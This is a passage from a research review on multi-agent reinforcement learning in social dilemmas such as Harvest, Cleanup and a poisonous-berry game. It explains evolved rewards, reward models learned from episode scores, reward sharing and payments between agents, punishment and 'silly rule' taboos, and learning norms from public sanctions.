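All the rewards for restraint and fairness described so far came from designers who wanted the agents to cooperate. In *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object that such rewards often come with no explanation of their origin, "relying on an innate disposition of the agents themselves". They add that a self-interested agent may have no good reason to adopt one.

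How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone studying why cooperation exists learns little from agents built to cooperate. An engineer who controls every agent may not mind, but has a problem once other people supply some of the agents, because those people would do best to build theirs without guilt.

Researchers have since tried to obtain the social reward from simulated evolution, from scores for whole episodes, and from payments between the agents.

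### Slow evolution and fast learning

In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues let evolution choose the reward. Each agent learns from its extrinsic reward plus an intrinsic reward u, which a tiny neural network computes:

u = v₁ · max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ · max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here f is a list of five numbers, each describing one player's income, starting with the agent's own. The weights w₁ and w₂ are also lists of five, and the whole network has 14 adjustable numbers. The designer still chooses to let an agent's reward depend on other agents' incomes, but evolution determines whether those incomes raise or lower the reward, and by how much.

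An agent's policy and its reward function change at different speeds. The agent updates its policy after at most 100 steps of play and treats its reward function as fixed. Reward networks evolve only after the agents have had millions of steps of experience, when slightly altered copies of successful networks replace unsuccessful ones. Success is measured by a slowly updated moving average of returns over whole episodes.

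This division between learning and evolution helps when payoffs come late. A learner with a discount factor of 0.99 gives almost no weight to apples that fail to grow 500 steps later. In evolution, every apple in the 1,000-step episode counts equally, so a reward network scores worse if it leads its agents to strip the orchard. The networks that survive give agents immediate feedback that reflects the results of many earlier episodes, so agents don't have to work out which eaten apple led to a bare patch.

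Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of input for f. The retrospective input is a running total of each player's past rewards, much like the one used for inequity aversion, in which the weight of each reward halves about every 27 steps. The prospective input is each player's own estimate of the discounted extrinsic reward it will collect.

In the experiments, the prospective input generally did worse than the retrospective one and was less stable. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is of little use until the agents have learned to predict their rewards well, whereas past rewards are informative from the start. The prospective input still looks better suited to delayed harm, because an agent's estimate of future reward can drop as soon as a patch dies, while its past rewards are still high.

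### Why generous rewards died out

At first, each agent had its own reward network, which evolution scored by that agent's return. The program drew groups of five agents at random from a population of 50. This setup failed in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest.

Suppose a generous reward network makes its agent clean the river, so that the agent gives up 2 apples and each of its four companions gains 1. In random groups, generous and selfish agents receive about the same amount from their companions, so the generous agent ends up 2 apples behind and evolution discards its network. In a group of five generous agents, however, each gains 4 apples from the others and gives up 2, so all five do better than the members of a selfish group.

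Wang and colleagues first changed how agents were matched, ranking them by how cooperative they had recently been and grouping those with similar ranks. They measured cooperativeness by the number of steps an agent spent cleaning in Cleanup, and by how far its return fell below its group's average in Harvest.

Another variant kept the random groups but had all five agents in an episode share one reward network. The program drew this network from a separate population of reward networks, and drew the agents' policies separately. Evolution scored each policy by its own agent's return and the reward network by the whole group's return, including fines.

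| Reward network | Groups | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Random | Total return of about 0 | Total return of about 400 |
| None | Sorted by cooperativeness | No improvement | No improvement |
| One per agent | Random | No improvement | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Sorted by cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by the group | Random | As good as sorting | As good as sorting |

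Sorting had no effect without a reward network, presumably because an agent still earned nothing for cleaning while it was learning. Sorting also requires an accurate measure of cooperation. The measure used in Harvest may not be accurate, since an agent with a low return may be restrained or just bad at finding apples.

The shared network with retrospective inputs also matched the hand-tuned inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues. The evolved weights differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two outer weights (v₁ and v₂) ended near zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that finding other agents' rewards rewarding was enough. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. Such a function could reward another agent's eating up to some level and penalize it beyond that, which would suit a game where agents can take too much.

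The shared network only partly answers the objection. Concern for the group emerged when the program scored reward networks by group returns and made every member use the same one. It did not emerge in the version where selfish individuals competed. Wang and colleagues compare the shared network to a cultural norm that spreads because the groups holding it do well. That is a plausible origin for a social reward, but it does not explain why a member would keep to the norm when ignoring it brings a higher return.

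Kinship would give an individual its own reason to cooperate. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) adds other agents' rewards to an agent's own, weighted by genetic similarity. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the players share three of four genes, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25, and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 1.75, so cooperation is better either way. With these payoffs, defecting against a cooperator becomes the better choice once similarity falls below two thirds, so the method doesn't explain restraint among strangers.

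Wang and colleagues also assume that agents know each other's rewards exactly. Later work suggests that social rewards can work without this knowledge. In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues compared agents that used their companions' true rewards with agents that applied their own reward function to their companions' experiences. With a social value orientation reward, the groups that used true rewards produced more in total, but their poorest member earned nothing throughout training. In the groups whose agents applied their own reward function, the poorest member's return rose to about 83.

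### Learning a reward from scores for whole episodes

People often find it easier to judge whether a group did well than to put a value on each action. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a method called Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP). The designer supplies a score for whole episodes, such as sustainability, equality or peace (the share of time that agents are not in time-out). A neural network, the reward model, then learns what reward to give for each action.

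Training repeats three steps:

1. Five agents play an episode of Harvest, and the program stores it with its score.
2. Each agent updates its policy with PPO, using the rewards that the model predicts from its own observation and action. It does not learn from the apple reward itself.
3. The program draws pairs of stored episodes and adjusts the reward model so that it ranks them as the scores do. Pairs with a larger difference in score count for more.

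To compare two episodes x and y, the model adds up its predicted rewards over all steps, which gives the sums s_x and s_y. The probability it assigns to x being the better episode is

P(x better than y) = exp(s_x) / (exp(s_x) + exp(s_y))

Suppose two episodes differ only in that the agents ate ten lone apples in the first and left them in the second, and the second scored higher. If the model predicts the same reward for eating and leaving a lone apple, the predicted rewards for the two episodes have equal sums, and the probability of the correct ranking is 0.5. If it predicts −0.3 for eating one and 0 for leaving it, the sums differ by 3 and the probability rises to 0.95. Training therefore lowers the predicted reward for eating lone apples. The predicted rewards for actions that are equally common in both episodes cancel out.

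As with evolution, a judgement of the whole episode becomes feedback at the moment of the act. But the model learns which acts correlate with good scores, not which ones cause them. A well-run orchard has more apples left near the end, so the model could learn to reward agents just for having apples in view. Caftory and colleagues don't claim that the model divides the credit correctly.

They tested two ways of applying the scores. Joint-Episode training adds up the predicted rewards of all five agents. Local-Trajectory training compares one agent's record from each episode and gives each record its group's ranking, so a restrained agent in a greedy group counts as a bad example.

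Agents trained with PPO on apple rewards alone stripped the field and never recovered. Agents trained with either version of MARP reached a stable, more cooperative pattern. The Joint-Episode model gave less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four neighbours. The Local-Trajectory model's rewards for the two did not differ significantly, yet its agents did about as well. Learning to spare isolated apples may therefore explain only part of the improvement, or none of it.

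The agents' behaviour depended on what the score measured. When the score was efficiency (the group's total reward per step) alone, equality declined steadily under Local-Trajectory training. When Caftory and colleagues multiplied efficiency by equality, both versions kept equality high, after a deeper early drop. Adding sustainability or peace to the score also improved those measures without reducing efficiency. Each result comes from five runs.

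Selfish PPO agents are a weak baseline. A designer who wants efficiency can reward every agent with the group's total reward, which worked well in Harvest in *SocialJax*. Caftory and colleagues didn't test this. MARP has a clearer advantage for aims such as peace or equality, which are hard to break down into a reward for each step.

All these results come from Harvest, with identical agents and scores that a formula computes without error. The game also suits the method because the same harmful act recurs many times in a bad episode. A rare act with large consequences would be much harder to identify from one score per episode. Caftory and colleagues also used no human judges, who would disagree with each other.

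Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, used a similar approach in a simpler game with two agents, one apple tree and no hidden information. They ranked 500 episodes of random play by how well the group's consumption, apple supply, equality and access to food held up after some of the apples disappeared. They used this ranking to learn a reward that both agents shared.

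Agents trained on some versions of the learned reward preserved the apples but ate few of them. Adding each agent's own apple reward to the learned reward worked better. In tests with several disruptions, these agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, and they ate more apples overall than ordinary PPO agents. In a larger game with four agents, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 for PPO.

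The best version used six features that the designers chose, including the number of apples left and the density of apples around each agent. Versions that learned from the raw state did worse, which Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute to too few ranked episodes. The designers' idea of good behaviour therefore influenced the reward through the features as well as the score.

Scoring episodes is a practical way to specify a social reward, but it doesn't explain where the reward comes from. The good disposition has to come from whoever chooses the score, and an owner who wants only apples has no reason to install the reward model.

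### Payments between agents

Other agents can also give an agent a reason to cooperate by transferring some of their own reward to it. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten Harvest agents an extra action that split 1 point among the agents in front of them. In one version, the giver lost that point. In two others, gifts came from a separate budget and did not reduce the giver's reward.

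Only the agents whose gifts came out of their own points avoided the long collapse in returns, and they reached their final performance nearly 2,000 training episodes earlier than the others. But by the end they had almost stopped giving, since each did better by keeping its points. Much of the benefit came from the time-out beam. Early in training, agents took random actions and kept losing points to accidental gifts, so they had a reason to knock out anyone within range. By the time apples became scarce, they could already aim well. When Lupu and Precup switched off both beams, these agents still became greedy, but more slowly than the rest, which suggests that gifts had encouraged some restraint.

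Gifts, like fines, usually change the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes, while ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each agent a separate incentive function. The agent estimates how a gift will change the recipient's next policy update, and how the recipient's new policy will affect the giver's own extrinsic return. In Cleanup with two agents, one learned to clean while the other harvested and rewarded it. Their return approached that of a pair trained centrally for joint reward.

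To do this, the agent giving rewards has to observe or estimate the recipient's observations, actions and rewards, and know how the recipient learns. It can also use that knowledge selfishly. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent giving rewards defected while inducing an ordinary learner to cooperate.

Payments of a fixed size can also become too small to encourage cooperation when rewards grow. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) try to remove this weakness in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. In one earlier scheme, agents exchange tokens of a set value. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, a token has to be worth at least 1 point to make cooperation the better choice. If every payoff becomes ten times as large, the token has to be worth at least 10, although the dilemma is the same.

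In DRIVE, an agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its learning signal, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it sent from its own signal. If one player keeps defecting against a cooperator, their payoffs of 5 and 0 swap, so the defector learns from 0 and the cooperator from 5. Cooperation is then the better choice whether the partner cooperates or defects. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten also multiplies the adjustment by ten.

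With constant rewards, the fixed tokens worked slightly better than DRIVE in a 12-agent Harvest game. When Altmann and colleagues made rewards grow, shrink or fluctuate during training, DRIVE maintained its level of cooperation except for brief dips when rewards came close to zero. The fixed tokens maintained theirs only in Harvest, and only when rewards grew steadily.

In groups larger than two, though, DRIVE does more than transfer reward between agents. If an agent reports a reward of 1 to three neighbours that average 0.2 each and report nothing themselves, each neighbour's signal rises by 0.8, or 2.4 in total, while the reporting agent's signal falls by only 0.8. The other 1.6 points come from no agent, so the designer is again adding an intrinsic reward. The method also depends on truthful replies, since a false one can penalise an agent that has done nothing wrong.

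In the method of Willis and colleagues, all agents agree before the game to keep a share s of their rewards and divide the rest equally among the others. This adds no new reward, and nobody has to decide how much to reward or penalize each act. Take a two-player game in which defecting adds 1 point to an agent's own reward and cooperating adds 3 to its partner's. After sharing, defecting is worth s to the agent and cooperating is worth 3(1 − s). Cooperating is better if s is below 3/4, so each agent has to give away more than a quarter of its reward.

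*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* trained groups of seven agents and estimated the largest workable share at between 29% and 33% in Harvest and between 25% and 29% in Cleanup. At a share of 29%, an agent's own apple is still worth about two and a half times as much to it as another agent's. In one trained Cleanup group, an agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its reward came entirely from its portion of the others' harvest.

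Sharing rewards in this way explains where the social reward comes from, which a built-in social reward leaves unexplained. The cleaner's reward comes from apples that other agents have picked, and those agents can gain by sharing because there would otherwise be fewer apples to pick. No agent needs to care about the others beforehand. However, the agents do need a currency that they all value equally and an agreement that binds them. To enforce the agreement, Willis and colleagues suggest courts, self-executing contracts or programs that can inspect each other's code. Without enforcement, an agent could accept its share of the others' apples and keep all of its own.

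## Punishment as a substitute for learning about delayed harm

Besides making agents keep an agreement, enforcement can steer them away from an act whose harm comes too late for them to connect it to the act. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, give the example of maize, which damages people's health in the long run unless they soak it in an alkaline solution before eating it. Many cultures that depend on maize soak it this way, often without knowing why. A cook whose neighbours scold her for skipping the soaking learns about her mistake the same day, whereas the illness would take years to appear.

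Köster and colleagues built a game to see whether reinforcement learners could benefit from punishment in the same way.

### The poisonous berry

Eight agents walk around a grid where berries of 24 colours grow. Each berry an agent eats is worth 4 points, and berries regrow so quickly that agents hardly compete for them. The pink ones are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, every berry it eats is worth 1 point instead of 4. The rules describe no recovery before the episode ends, after 1,000 steps. No agent can see who is poisoned, so the only symptom is the lower reward.

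The poison in the berry game harms only the agent that eats it, so an agent that understood it would avoid pink berries for its own sake, whatever the others did. Harm is delayed in Harvest too, but most of the problem there comes from rivalry, which the berry game leaves out.

The delay does not make the poison cheap. Suppose an agent eats a berry every 10 steps and uses a discount factor of 0.99, as these agents did. From step 100 on, it loses 3 points per berry, which adds up to a discounted cost of

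3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ × (1 + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + …) = 3 × 0.366 / (1 − 0.904) ≈ 11.5

The pink berry is worth 4 points, so the net loss from eating it is about 7.5 points. An agent still gains from eating one if it finds a berry less than once every 32 steps or has fewer than about 140 steps left, because it then loses less than 4 points to the poison. Otherwise, a competent forager should avoid pink berries, even after discounting.

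The agent's main difficulty is identifying which berry caused the drop in reward, because it eats about ten others between the pink berry and the drop. The training method made this harder because it updated each network from stretches of 100 steps, which is exactly the length of the delay. The pink berry and its effect therefore practically never appeared in the same stretch, and the network could link them only through its own predictions of future reward.

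Repetition doesn't help much either. If all colours are equally common, an agent that eats at random every 10 steps eats about four pink berries per episode. Under these rules only the first does any harm, because the agent is already poisoned or about to be when it eats the others. Most of the pink berries it eats therefore appear safe.

### A mark that only others can see

Agents can fire a punishing beam at each other, and the environment can make a berry colour taboo. An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked by a change of colour that only the other agents can see. If another agent hits it with the beam, the mark disappears and the shooter gains 35 points, minus the 20 points deducted for every hit.

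| Target | Shooter | Target's loss | Effect on the group's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The mark is a legitimacy signal, which shows agents when the group regards punishment as justified. The 35 points are an enforcement reward, given for sanctioning a violation. The environment provides this reward, so it isn't strictly intrinsic, but Köster and colleagues use it to represent any motive for punishing, internal or external. They compare the arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official could publicly label an act unlawful but ordinary citizens had to punish the offender.

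This reward is designed to remove the agents' reason to leave punishment to others. Such second-order free-riding makes punishment very unlikely among self-interested agents in Harvest. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is "exogenously determined and hefty" and that they have not shown how it could evolve.

Punishing is still a gamble for an agent that has not learned to recognise the mark. If the target is marked with probability p, the shooter's expected reward is

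15p − 20(1 − p) = 35p − 20

This is positive only if p is above 20/35, or about 57%. If the shooter also misses one berry, worth 4 points, while chasing the target, p has to exceed 24/35, or about 69%. The large penalty for a mistake discourages agents from firing indiscriminately.

### Punishing first, complying later

Köster and colleagues trained populations of 12 agents and drew eight of them at random for each episode. Every agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own rewards. The populations lived under one of three sets of rules:

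| Condition | Taboo colours | Populations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | None | 5 |
| Important rule | Pink (poisonous) | 15 |
| Silly rule | Pink and one harmless colour | 15 |

Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall during training. In both conditions with a taboo, that time soon dropped well below the no-taboo level.

The agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents, which quickly raised the group's return. They learned this fastest where there were no taboos, because no agent could gain from firing. In the conditions with a taboo, agents then hit marked agents much more often. Later, both these hits and the number of taboo berries eaten declined, which suggests that punishment became rarer because there were fewer violations.

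This order makes sense because an agent can learn what to avoid only when the others punish reliably. If they often miss or take a long time to catch a violator, the fine is almost as hard to trace to the berry as the poison is. The same thing happened in Harvest when Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy penalty.

The timing of the fine probably matters more than its size. A 35-point fine that came 100 steps late would have a discounted value of 12.8, hardly more than the poison's 11.5. But a good enforcer punishes the agent much sooner, when it has eaten only a few other berries, and the whole loss arrives in a single step.

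After the initial learning, groups with a taboo also had a higher collective return than groups without one, even with the points lost through punishment included. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. An agent that eats every 10 steps loses about 0.3 points per step while poisoned. The group loses 20 points from a correct punishment, which makes up for that loss if it prevents about 70 steps of poisoning. The group loses 55 points from a mistaken punishment, which does not prevent any poisoning.

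### The benefit of a pointless taboo

The most surprising result concerns the second taboo, on a harmless berry. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call such prohibitions "silly rules", meaning that nobody else is materially better off when a person complies. Such a rule can still mean a great deal to the people who follow it. The paper's example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, whose men use only dark feathers on their arrows, although bright ones would presumably fly just as well. Others mock the one man who uses bright feathers, on unusually long arrows.

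The taboo on poison would also be silly by that definition, since the poison harms only the eater. Köster and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a taboo that brings no direct benefit to anyone. Their agents could not tell the two taboos apart, because both produced the same mark and the same fine, and the agents learned to avoid both colours.

Later in training, groups with two taboos, one of them harmless, ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one taboo, although twice as many such berries were around. They also spent less time poisoned. A harmless taboo should lower a group's score, because agents give up some good berries and each punishment for eating one takes 20 points from the group. Early in training, groups with two taboos did commit more violations and punish more, but their violations then fell faster and to a lower level.

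The gain in collective return was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared the 15 populations with one taboo to the 15 with two. The groups with the pointless taboo did better in three of the periods:

| Period of training | t (28 degrees of freedom) | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth | 3.94 | 0.0005 |
| Fifth | 3.26 | 0.003 |
| Sixth | 2.43 | 0.022 |

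The results for the fourth and fifth periods remain significant after correcting for ten comparisons, but the result for the sixth does not. With 15 populations in each group, a t of 3.94 corresponds to a large gap of about 1.4 standard deviations.

In a 2021 draft of the article, Köster and colleagues suggest possible reasons why groups with the pointless taboo lost their advantage even though they continued to avoid poison better. Maintaining a rule that serves no material purpose may have been a burden, or agents may have avoided taboo berries clumsily, for example by moving more slowly in general. The pointless taboo therefore speeds up learning, but a group that has already learned to enforce its rules gains little or nothing from it.

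### Is it really practice?

Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit of a second taboo to practice in punishing. To catch a violator, an agent has to notice the mark, chase the target and aim. These skills don't depend on which berry the violator ate, so practice with one taboo carries over to the other. But an agent has to learn to avoid each taboo colour separately. A second taboo creates more violators to practise on, so the group becomes good at punishing sooner, and its members learn sooner to leave the pink berries alone.

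If this is right, populations that punish more early in training should spend less time poisoned later. Köster and colleagues tested this across populations by comparing punishment in the first fifth of training with time spent poisoned in the second fifth.

They also tested agents one at a time. They copied each agent at 20 points in training and put each copy in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. They then measured how quickly it ate the berry or hit the marked agent, with a limit of 30 steps. The agents did not learn during these tests, and no other learners were present. Agents from groups with two taboos hit the marked agent more readily and avoided the poisonous berry more.

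| Early behaviour and later outcome | Correlation with one taboo | Correlation with two taboos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punishment in the group, time spent poisoned | −0.79 (p = 0.0004) | −0.39 (p = 0.15) |
| Hitting a marked agent in the test room, eating the poisonous berry there | −0.86 (p < 0.0001) | −0.46 (p = 0.085) |

All four correlations have the expected sign, but those for groups with two taboos are not significant. The correlation of −0.39 was −0.5 in the 2021 draft. The two-taboo correlations could be weaker even if the expected relationship holds, because nearly all of these populations punished a lot and ate little poison, which leaves less variation to correlate. With only 15 populations per condition, chance could also explain much of the difference.

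The experiment shows that adding the second taboo caused the faster learning, because Köster and colleagues changed nothing else. It is less clear whether the taboo did this by giving agents practice in punishing. A population that learns quickly in general would punish well early and avoid poison early, even if neither caused the other. The tests on single agents confirm that agents had learned both skills, but they don't rule out this explanation, because the agents had learned them in the same groups.

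At least two other mechanisms could contribute. The first taboo may be easier to obey once there is a second one. Before anyone receives a fine, all berries give the same reward when eaten, so training does little to make a network distinguish their colours. Fines for two colours provide twice as much training signal for doing so as fines for one, and the ability to distinguish colours may carry over from one taboo to the other, which would make compliance, too, partly a general skill.

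A second taboo may also reduce the points that agents lose by punishing carelessly. Suppose that agents eat a berry of random colour every 10 steps and that all 24 colours are equally common. An unmarked agent then becomes marked after 240 steps on average with one taboo, and after 120 with two. Suppose also that agents fire without regard to marks, so that each is hit every 200 steps. In the long run, about 45% of agents are marked if there is one taboo and 63% if there are two. A random shot breaks even when 57% of agents are marked, so it loses about 4 points on average with one taboo and gains about 2 with two.

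A beginner in a group with one taboo might therefore stop using the beam before it has learned to recognise the mark. This depends on the rate of hits, which is made up here. The second taboo would change this outcome only if agents were hit once every 160 to 320 steps. At most, the effect could have slowed learning, since groups with one taboo did become good at punishing.

A cleaner test would add marked dummies that eat nothing but that agents can hit for the usual reward. If a second taboo helps only by giving agents practice in punishing, the dummies should help just as much, and a second taboo should not help newcomers who join a group that already punishes well.

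If the practice explanation is right, a second taboo should also matter less in a larger group, where an agent meets more violators anyway. It should matter more when there are more colours, because each taboo berry then makes up a smaller share of what agents eat and practice is scarcer. A longer delay before the poison takes effect shouldn't change how agents learn to punish, because the mark appears immediately. But it reduces what a group gains by avoiding the poison, since less of the episode is left when the poison takes effect.

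### Pointless rules as a source of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proposed a different benefit of pointless rules, one that doesn't involve skill. In their model, members can learn from these rules whether their group still punishes violations.

Each simulated group has 100 members, some of whom always punish violations while the rest never do. Members meet in random pairs, with one as the potential victim of a rule violation by an outsider and the other as a bystander. The outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys and loses 1 point when the outsider doesn't. Obeying or breaking a silly rule has no effect on points, but everyone still sees whether the bystander is a punisher. Punishers lose a small amount from their score in every meeting for signaling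 that they are ready to punish.

Leaving the group is worth 0, so apart from the signalling cost, membership is worthwhile if more than half the members are punishers. Members don't know the true share of punishers and estimate it from the bystanders they have seen. Silly rules are added on top of the important ones, so if 90% of rules are silly, a member sees ten bystanders for every meeting that involves an important rule and can estimate the share of punishers at little risk.

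Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran 1,000 groups under each setting and found that the value of silly rules depends on what members already know:

- When 60% of members were punishers and everyone was fairly sure of it, silly rules only added costs. If signalling was expensive, groups with many such rules shrank and collapsed more often.
- When 60% were punishers but members had become very unsure, cheap silly rules helped. With 90% silly rules, about three quarters of the groups were still there after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules that survived lost most of their members first.
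- When only 40% were punishers and members were unsure, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner. This was the better outcome for the members, since they were losing points by staying.

These members know from the start how to recognise a violation, and each has a fixed readiness to punish. Silly rules can help them only by reducing uncertainty. The agents in Köster and colleagues' study had to learn what the mark meant and how to hit a moving target, so a pointless taboo could also give them practice at both.

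Both accounts predict that the benefit fades once a group has settled down, and the berry experiment shows this pattern. They differ on a group that is uncertain but already skilled, such as one that has just received many new members who know how to punish. Pointless rules should help such a group under the information account but not under the practice account.

*NormGym* (2026) uses arbitrary norms to test whether a newcomer can infer the current norm from public sanctions. Its 50 norms cover matters such as where an agent may go or who gets a contested resource. Because the norms are arbitrary, a language model can't recall them from its training data.

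### Who knows that the berry is poisonous?

Köster and colleagues knew that pink berries were harmful and made them taboo in the rules of the berry game. The agents therefore never had to discover the harm and only had to learn, as a group, to enforce the taboo. Punishment mostly shifted the problem of tracing delayed harm to its cause from the agents to whoever chose the taboos.

The agents also avoided the harmless taboo berry, so they were evidently responding to fines. If the poison moved to berries of another colour and the taboos stayed the same, nothing in the game would help the agents notice. They would keep avoiding pink berries and, judging by the groups without rules, would go on eating the new poisonous ones. People can change a taboo when they learn more about the harm, but the taboos in this game are fixed. Letting agents infer their own rules would require a different system.

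The failure of agents without a taboo also depends on how they learn. These agents learned from stretches of 100 steps, exactly as long as the delay before the poison took effect, and had to remember what they had eaten. Longer stretches, or observations that listed recently eaten colours, might have let them discover the poison without punishment.

### Tracing the delayed effect directly

The alternative is to improve temporal credit assignment itself. *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards, 2025) presents a game designed for this purpose, also with berries. The game is inspired by Manitokan, effigies where people of the Plains Indigenous nations in North America left surplus goods for passing travellers.

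In the experiment, four agents move around a 30 × 30 grid divided into quarters, each with its own type of berry. Agents can pick berries up and put them down, and trees in the centre mark a place where they could leave some for each other. An agent receives its main reward only at the end of the episode, and this reward grows exponentially with the number of different berry types it has collected. Each step carries a small penalty. If each agent brought spare berries to the centre, all four could obtain a varied collection without walking far.

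Despite the study's title, no reciprocity emerged. The agents learned with versions of PPO, the standard algorithm that also performed badly in Harvest. They dropped berries fairly often early in training, when their behaviour was still largely random. Over 7,000 episodes, they began to hold their berries for longer and almost stopped dropping them. They mostly stayed in their own quarter. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such games need new algorithms for temporal credit assignment but do not propose one.

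Better credit assignment might not be enough to prevent hoarding in this game. An agent gets no reward for leaving a berry, which helps whoever finds it. Leaving berries is worthwhile only if others do the same, so an agent that perfectly traced the effects of its actions could still learn to hoard. The experiment doesn't show how much of the hoarding came from the delayed reward and how much from this incentive.

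*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) studies a task without the conflict of interest. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent receives a small reward for opening its own door. If the agents open both doors within 150 steps, each also receives a collective reward equal to the sum of the two individual rewards. When the individual rewards are equal, an agent therefore gets three times as much if both doors open as it does if only its own opens.

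An agent only has to drop the key after using it, and it loses nothing by doing so. But it sees only the nine cells around it, so it may not see the other agent pick up the key. The other agent can't tell whether somebody left the key for it. Malenfant and Richards call such an act a hidden gift.

None of the nine learning methods tested, including several designed for assigning credit within a team, led agents to the collective reward as often as acting at random did. With several of the methods, agents almost stopped dropping the key. Showing agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

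Showing each agent its own last action did help. Because the agents had a memory, they could now remember that they had dropped the key before the collective reward arrived. With this information, agents trained by a plain policy-gradient method, which lacks PPO's limits on the size of each learning step, opened both doors far more often than random agents. The PPO agents and the specialised team methods still failed.

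The successful agents were erratic, with large swings in their success rate. One reason is that the value of dropping the key depends on what the other agent does with it, and that agent is still learning. Malenfant and Richards therefore add a correction to each learning step, which estimates how the collective reward changes as policies change. They scale it by

Ψ = 1 / E[log π(a | o)]

where π(a | o) is the probability that a policy gives to action a after observation o. The logarithm is close to zero when a policy is almost certain of its action, so the correction is largest then. In the original derivation, π is the other agent's policy. In the version that worked best, each agent uses its own policy instead, on the grounds that both agents have the same task and the same best policy. It then needs no access to the other agent's network.

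After longer training, the agents reached a fairly high success rate with or without the correction. Agents that used their own policy for the correction had the steadiest results. The record of past actions therefore made the task learnable, and the correction made learning more reliable. The correction relies on the designer to separate the collective part of the reward from the individual part.

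Given this result, adding the list of eaten colours to the berry game looks promising. An agent there would also benefit from knowing which of its acts caused the later change, and no other agent prevents it from acting on that knowledge. An agent that traced the lower rewards to pink berries would have a reason to avoid them, and the group would be spared the losses from punishing.

Harvest is different because much of the harm falls on others. In the lone-apple calculation, a sharer who faces a 5% risk of theft does 0.8 points better by eating the apple, so even an agent with perfect credit assignment would learn to eat it. A prompt 50-point fine would make eating the worse choice if it followed the act more than 1.6% of the time. But Harvest doesn't mark the agent that ate the last apple of a patch, or reward agents for firing the beam in response.

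## Rewarding agents for punishing what the group punishes

In the berry game, the designers chose which berries were taboo, and the environment marked every agent that ate one. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) instead had agents learn what counts as a violation by watching whom the group punishes. Their Classifier Norm Model gives an agent an enforcement reward for punishing behaviour that its group tends to punish, and takes reward away for punishing behaviour that the group tends to leave alone. Nobody specifies the content of the norm beforehand, so it emerges from learning, as Du and colleagues point out.

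### Sanctions that everyone can see

An agent has a *sanctioning opportunity* whenever it can punish another agent, which in these games means the other agent is within range of its beam. Firing counts as disapproval, and any other action counts as approval, even if the agent is eating and hasn't noticed that the other agent is free-riding.

The sanctions are *public* because every agent receives a record of all these opportunities, wherever they occurred. Each entry lists who could have punished whom, what the potential punisher saw just beforehand, and whether it fired. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to gossip, or to a shared database of drivers honking at each other.

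The record could include everything the potential punisher had seen and done, but they used only a single image. This is enough in their games because an agent's colour shows what it has recently been doing. They compare this to the way an adult can scold a child with chocolate on its face without having seen the child steal the cookie.

Inequity aversion requires agents to know each other's rewards. Companies may want to keep their agents' rewards secret, and a human driver can't broadcast a reward but can honk. Public sanctions avoid this requirement, but all agents have to agree in advance on which acts count as sanctions. Every shot also counts as disapproval, even if an agent fires only to drive a rival away from a berry.

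### The classifier and the bonus

Each agent has two separate neural networks. One is its policy, and the other is a classifier that predicts whether agents would punish in a given situation. Training works as follows:

1. The agents play, and each receives the public record.
2. Each agent trains its own classifier on the images in the record. The output Ψ is a number between 0 and 1, and it should be high for situations in which agents punished.
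3. When an agent looks at its surroundings, its policy also receives the classifier's verdict, which is "punish" if Ψ is at least 0.5.
4. If the agent fires at another, it receives a bonus α if the verdict was "punish" and loses β if it wasn't. If it doesn't fire, it receives neither.
5. The agent updates its policy to increase the discounted sum of its extrinsic reward and these bonuses and penalties.
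6. After a set number of steps, the classifier stops learning, while the policy continues.

Vinitsky and colleagues give the stopping point as 50 million steps, although their settings for one of the two games list 100 million.

The classifier learns by minimising

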